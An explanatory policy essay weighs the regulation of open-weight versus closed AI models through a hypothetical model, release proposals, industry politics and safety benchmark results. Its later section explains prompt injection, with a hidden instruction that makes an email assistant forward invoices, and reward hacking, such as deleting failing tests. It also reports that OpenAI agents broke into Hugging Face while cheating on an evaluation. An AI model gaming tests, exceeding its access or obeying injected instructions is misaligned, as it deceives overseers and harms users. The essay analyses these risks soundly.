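Suppose a 40-person company in Boston has trained a model called Heron and wants to publish its weights. Heron finds and exploits software flaws about as well as the best closed models did four months ago. It is weak in biology, where testers who fine-tune it to do harm get little more help from it than from a search engine.

| Proposal | What happens to Heron | If a Chinese company had made it |
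|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Vetted researchers can download it; others use a sandbox | The same, if China's institutes apply the same thresholds |
| Risk zones | Security firms get it first and the public some weeks later | The same, if the company follows the framework |
| Antitrust trade | The company publishes it at once | The company publishes it at once |
| One compulsory test | The government blocks publication of the weights | The company publishes it, unless China has agreed to similar tests |

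These outcomes assume that Heron exceeds the hacking thresholds in the first and last proposals. Its weakness in biology doesn't offset this under either proposal, because the weights include the hacking skill. Under the risk zones, the company also considers what Heron adds beyond other open models. If those models are nearly as good at hacking, Heron probably belongs in the yellow zone, unless it crosses the red line for cyberattacks.

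The antitrust trade doesn't affect Heron because its developer hasn't asked for an exemption. If OpenAI had made Heron and accepted the trade, independent evaluators would test it, and if it failed, OpenAI would have to find something safer to publish. A dangerous model from a small company could therefore reach the public more easily than the same model from a large one.

The compulsory test would often be stricter for an open model than for a closed one. If a competitor had a closed model with exactly Heron's abilities, the competitor could pass by adding filters and monitoring accounts, but Heron's developer has no equivalent safeguards to offer. Masnick (2026), in *frontier models*, complained in a headline that Anthropic wanted to ban "everything that makes them good". He exaggerates, since less capable open models would be exempt. The difference in treatment seems justified when the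 danger is serious, but supporters of a single test should admit that it exists.

For a model made in China, every outcome depends on cooperation or on the company's own choice. This is the most serious objection to the compulsory test, because if an equally capable Chinese model is available, blocking Heron protects hardly anyone and costs its developer a great deal. Governments still have some influence. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work if officials apply them at the right points. Tse and colleagues expect the sites and companies that distribute models to do some of the identity checks and monitoring that developers can't.

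China may also have its own reasons to act. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. The programme suggests that a major security incident could change how Beijing manages open releases. If so, China might not agree to common rules until after an incident that those rules could have prevented.

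### Regulating harmful use instead

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Jensen Huang argue that governments should regulate harmful uses instead of making special rules for openness. R Street notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan also lets developers choose between open and closed. Under this approach, Heron's developer would publish the weights, and the police would pursue anyone who used the model to break into a hospital.

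This approach would cost small developers nothing, and it has no thresholds that could go out of date. It also helps with foreign models, because a law against hacking applies to a criminal in Boston wherever the model was developed. Enforcement against users is indispensable for fraud and sexual images made without consent, whatever the rules for developers, because the offenders are numerous and often have something to lose.

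Punishment works much less well against people the police can't reach or who don't expect to survive. It also comes after the harm, which matters most when one attack could kill thousands. thezvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks, so lawmakers must give up one or the other.

A government could make a catastrophe less likely without regulating models, for instance by requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, a measure Tse and colleagues mention. An attacker with a helpful model would then still struggle to get the materials. But such measures don't stop every attack, and most hacking has no equivalent checkpoint because it needs only a computer and a connection. Regulating only how models are used therefore leaves some risk that rules on their release could reduce.

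### Staged and delayed release

Developers have options between publishing the weights on the first day and never publishing them. A *staged release* widens access from one group to the next. A *delayed release* makes the weights public after a period in which the model is available only through the developer's service or to selected partners. Z.ai combined the two with GLM-5.3. Its security partners tested the model, then the company opened the API more widely, and later it published the weights.

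Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed a staged path from a monitored API to full release. Access widens only when the evidence supports it, according to SmarterX. Unless the developer decides in advance what evidence would stop the next stage, it will probably find a reason to continue.

The developer also needs evidence of what an attacker could do with an altered copy of the model. Six months without incident on an API don't provide this, because they only show how customers behave under filters and monitoring. A staged release therefore still needs tampering tests before the last stage. Until those tests are done, a sandbox is safer for vetted users than a download they could pass on, although it gives researchers less freedom to examine the model.

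A delay adds to the time defenders already have because of the capability lag. Heron is four months behind the closed frontier, so three more months would give defenders seven, provided they had access to the closed models from the start. Ending the delay when the most important fixes have reached users would make more sense than setting a fixed date. Somebody other than the developer should probably decide when that has happened, because the developer wants to publish and some defenders will always want more time.

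Rival releases also limit how long a lab can keep a model's abilities from attackers by delaying the release of its weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier. If a lab launches a leading closed model and promises to publish its weights after 180 days, but another developer publishes an equally capable model after 93, the last 87 days of the delay still keep the weights from the lab's own users but no longer keep the ability from attackers. The whole delay could be useful against hacking if open models still trail closed ones in that area by the six to seven months that Epoch AI estimated in October.

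The Manhattan Institute's trade could lead to many delayed releases if labs met their obligation by publishing older models. But businesses want a release date they can rely on, and evaluators may need to extend a delay for safety. A lab could promise to publish a model each year without saying which one, so that an evaluator could hold back a dangerous model without breaking the schedule.

Delaying release achieves little if a model could seriously help with biological weapons, so its developer could keep it at the vetted stage indefinitely. But the model would then be closed, with a long list of approved users.

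## Why the choice is presented as either-or

A model that only approved researchers can download is partly open, but public arguments about AI seldom consider such arrangements. Asawa and Gonzalez, two academic computer scientists, described the two usual camps in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026). One camp thinks powerful models are too dangerous to spread, and wants only a few laboratories to build them and access to be tightly controlled. The other thinks talk of danger mainly helps those laboratories shut out competitors, and wants open weights as a check on them. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both worries legitimate and the choice between them false.

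Most of the people involved say they reject the choice too. PC Gamer quoted Jensen Huang as saying at Nvidia's GTC conference, "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It’s proprietary and open." The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that OpenAI told the *New York Times* that both kinds of model have a role. The debate may still split into two sides for at least five reasons: nobody can take back published weights, laws need categories, companies have money at stake, open-source software is a familiar comparison, and the leading open models are Chinese.

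### From one model to the whole industry

The choice between open and closed is close to binary for any one model, because a developer can't take back weights it has published. The industry as a whole can have both, since one company can publish a model while another keeps its own closed, but it is easy to assume that the same either-or choice applies.

Mark Zuckerberg makes this jump in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026. He asks readers to imagine that one person has a superintelligent system for cybersecurity and could break into almost anything. He then imagines that everyone has one, and concludes that all systems would become more secure. He doesn't discuss the cases in between, such as giving defenders the best model a few months before everyone else. Later he expects defenders to have more computing power and sometimes better models, so he doesn't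 think access has to be equal.

Meta makes both kinds of model. It trained Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, by distilling its larger closed model, Muse Spark (Fortune, 2026). In October it announced a closed model, Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

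Treating the choice as either-or is more reasonable for a single dangerous ability, since the risk of deliberate misuse depends on the least guarded model that has it. A single release can therefore determine who has that ability, although it determines very little about AI in general. This helps explain why people who fear a catastrophe see only two options, but not why companies that make both open and closed models so often argue as if they had to choose.

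### Categories in law

A law has to specify whom it covers, and "open" and "closed" are convenient terms for doing so. The White House used this distinction in August when it excluded all open-weight models from its voluntary tests.

But officials can use categories other than openness. California's SB 1047 used computing power and cost, yet people still debated the bill as a threat to open source. In July the Trump administration discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder. Those measures depended on the developer's nationality as well as on openness.

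Lawmakers draw lines because they need categories, but that need does not explain why people keep returning to the line between open and closed models. The need may help this distinction last, since an official can see whether a model's weights are public without testing the model.

### What OpenAI and Meta released, and when

If companies take positions on openness mainly for commercial reasons, their release decisions should change as their businesses do. After its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and its successors through an API, and did not release the weights of another general language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss that July for more safety testing. By then OpenAI had the closed o3, which did better on most of the tests for dangerous capabilities, so it returned to open weights without releasing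 the weights of its best model.

Meta began with open weights, moved away from them and then partly returned. In 2024, when Meta was publishing its Llama models, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". By July 2025 he was also writing about the risks of superintelligence, according to Fortune (2025). Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Fortune (2026) reported, however, that Meta hoped to open later versions. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October.

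Both companies have ended up publishing some models while keeping their most advanced ones closed. The reason could be commercial, because customers pay most for the best model, while a free one can attract developers. It could also be safety, because the best model is usually the most dangerous. The release histories can't show which reason mattered more. Stronger evidence would be a model that a company withheld when it had little to gain commercially. GPT-2 comes closest, because OpenAI had no AI product to protect in early 2019. Its caution then is some evidence that safety concerns can matter on their own.

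Meta can also afford openness more easily than Anthropic can. It made $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, as PPC Land pointed out, so it doesn't depend on selling access to a model. Fortune suggested that Meta's return to open weights might partly be an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### Chips, distribution and lobbying

Nvidia benefits when more people run AI models, because most models need its chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by developing their own chips. Users of open models could replace some of the business Nvidia would lose.

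In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for about $12.93 billion. The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Huang has promised that the site will stay open to other companies' models and chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. The deal is not due to close until the first half of 2027. People who use open weights depend less on a model's developer, but they can still depend on whoever owns the site where they find the model. Nvidia also backs OpenAI and Anthropic, so "proprietary and open" describes its own investments.

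The closed developers had interests too. According to The Decoder's summary of the *New York Times* report, OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security in urging the administration to restrict their Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised a response because they feared the two companies would entrench themselves. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. OpenAI reportedly kept lobbying for restrictions after signing the July letter defending open weights (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*).

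These claims warrant some caution. The newspaper's sources were current and former officials in government and industry, some of whom may have wanted to embarrass a competitor. Anthropic declined to comment, and Amodei had publicly opposed a ban. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes a narrower request, for government help against copying through large-scale distillation. A company can want that help without wanting to ban open models.

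The start-ups that wrote to the White House in July had as much at stake as the laboratories. They warned that a ban on Chinese open models would hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

Commercial interests explain much of the summer's argument, because a proposed ban forces companies to support or oppose it even if they would prefer something in between. But these interests don't always divide companies by openness. OpenAI, Google and Meta released their models in quite different ways in 2024, yet all three opposed SB 1047.

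### The analogy with open-source software

Many people in the AI industry grew up with open-source software and apply its lessons to AI. Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source systems have proven more secure because more people can find their flaws, strengthen the systems and upgrade to the latest version.

The comparison holds for most of the benefits of downloading a model, such as the freedom to adapt, study and keep using it.

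The comparison with open-source software works less well for repairs. A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can usually point to the faulty lines and send in a correction. Nobody can locate a mistake by reading a model's billions of weights, so the usual remedy is more training, which may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Thousands of volunteers can also improve a program piece by piece, whereas training a leading model takes one organisation with a great deal of money and computing power. People who misuse a model also don't want it repaired, unlike most users of a faulty program.

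Zuckerberg's example from AI is also weaker than he suggests. He writes that companies such as Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities, but Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack its staff had already contained. This use doesn't show that open models make systems harder to break into.

The history of software is a poor argument for treating open and closed models as an either-or choice. In 2001 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, compared the open-source operating system Linux to a cancer. Microsoft now sells Linux servers through its cloud service and led the July letter in favour of open weights. The analogy with software gives people two familiar sides to join, but open and closed software have long been used together, and companies routinely build closed products on open-source code.

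### Rivalry with China

When Meta released Muse Spark Open, its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, called it the most capable American open-weight model and ended his list of its features with "america!" and a flag. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued in August that foreign laboratories have an advantage because American ones face more restrictions on training data, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. He wanted the government to reduce those restrictions, but thought limiting access to foreign open models would not work.

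A model's nationality and its openness are separate questions, but they were easy to confuse in the summer of 2026. The best-known open models were Chinese, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were closed. Critics of open weights could therefore seem to be warning about China, and supporters could seem to be defending Chinese companies, which gave American supporters a strong reason to present open weights as patriotic.

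This explains much of the heated debate in Washington, but the division is older. Californians were already arguing about open source in 2024, when the largest open model in the debate was Meta's. Rivalry with China also doesn't always lead to extreme policies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. Instead, Washington seemed to be moving towards procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open models.

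Commercial interests and China together probably explain why the argument became so fierce in 2026. The fact that released weights can't be recalled better explains why people with nothing to gain from the either-or framing find it plausible.

### Whether the label predicts safety

A simple label would still be useful if people could use it to tell which models were safer. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. The results of two of these benchmarks differ considerably on which models are safer.

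In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an assistant that sorts email might open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack indirect because it reaches the model through outside material such as emails and documents.

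*Reward hacking* means exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. A model told to repair a program until it passes every test might delete the tests that fail. In an extreme case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation.

The table shows some of the best and worst results, as reported by iAfrica. The figure for Kimi comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

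| Test | Model | Weights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Closed | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Closed | 2.5% |
| Prompt injection | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open | 64.7% |
| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Open | 94.3% |
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% |
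| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

Open models were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection, and the gap per attack is larger than the rates suggest. Each rate is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If each attack has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. Nemotron's rate of 94.3 per cent then means that about one attack in six succeeds, and Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 2.3 per cent means that about one in 650 does. Real attacks aren't independent, so these figures are rough.

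Even the best closed models can be compromised. If one attack in 650 succeeds, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has an almost 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in an earlier competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

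Whether a model is open or closed is much less informative about reward hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results, and open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* points out that two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse than those open models. A customer who knew only that a model was closed could get one with a reward hacking rate of 0.8 per cent or 62.8 per cent. Even the developer's name can mislead, since Google made the models that did best on prompt injection and the one that did worst on reward hacking.

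Closed models also differ greatly in how well they resist deliberate misuse. In July, FAR.AI, a non-profit, tested four of them with publicly documented methods of getting past safeguards. The cost of finding a method that worked reliably was more than a hundred times higher for the strongest model than for the weakest, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Publishing a model's weights does not in itself make the model easier to fool or more likely to cheat. Before Meta opened any Muse weights, it reported that the closed Muse Spark was susceptible to prompt injection but showed little reward hacking. Publishing that model's weights would have changed Meta's ability to correct it, but not how it behaved. The open models' poor results on prompt injection probably reflect how much work their developers put into the problem, and they could increase that work without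 closing their models.

Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, so there is no obvious sign that the partnership produced a flattering result.

### The case for keeping two categories

People who use the two categories can reply that the categories show who can control a model and were never meant to predict how often it cheats. Google could correct Gemini 3.8 Flash for everyone, but Nvidia couldn't do the same for Nemotron. Rules about recalling models or monitoring their users depend on this difference.

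The categories are also simple. A journalist or a small company can check whether a model's weights are available to download, while specialists may disagree for months about whether the model crosses a threshold for biological weapons. Regulators can enforce a rule about publication fairly easily against a company in their own country, because a large developer can't publish a model in secret and still expect people to use it. A more precise rule could protect people less than a crude one if nobody has the staff to apply it.

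These are good reasons to keep the distinction, but only for rules about control. A hospital choosing an assistant to read its email should care much more about the prompt injection results. A hard boundary also creates odd cases, such as a model that 5,000 approved researchers can download. Its developer can refuse new applicants but can't retrieve the copies already handed out.

### Capability, danger and deployment

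Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open are both open-weight models, but Glimmer can run on a personal computer with one graphics card, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta gave the larger model extra safety training because others can modify it, and that Meta says the model passed its release criteria. A single rule for both would probably be too strict for Glimmer or too lax for Muse Spark Open.

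The risk of an open release also depends on the type of danger. Prompt injection mostly harms the people who use a model, so they have a reason to install a better version. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no such reason, and a model that cheats can cause damage that neither its user nor its developer wanted. The same open release could therefore be acceptable when judged on prompt injection, reckless when judged on cyberattacks, and no worse than a closed release when judged on cheating.

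Who runs a model, and how, also matters. OpenAI's models had their guardrails removed for testing when they attacked Hugging Face, as Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains, so the label "closed" was no guide to how dangerous they were at that moment. Muse Spark Open, by contrast, can be downloaded or used through several hosting companies, which can add their own filters.

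Asawa and Gonzalez want to create institutions between the open and closed camps, with enough money and computing power for independent researchers to study the most advanced models. The researchers could examine a closed model's weights through secure access without publishing them, and the laboratories would not decide what they may study or when their access ends. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with medicine, where companies develop drugs but regulators and outside scientists help judge them. The institutions would not give Airbnb a model to adapt or a hospital one to run on its own computers. Some people also want open weights because outsiders otherwise have to take a laboratory's word for what its models can do, and the institutions would address that concern.
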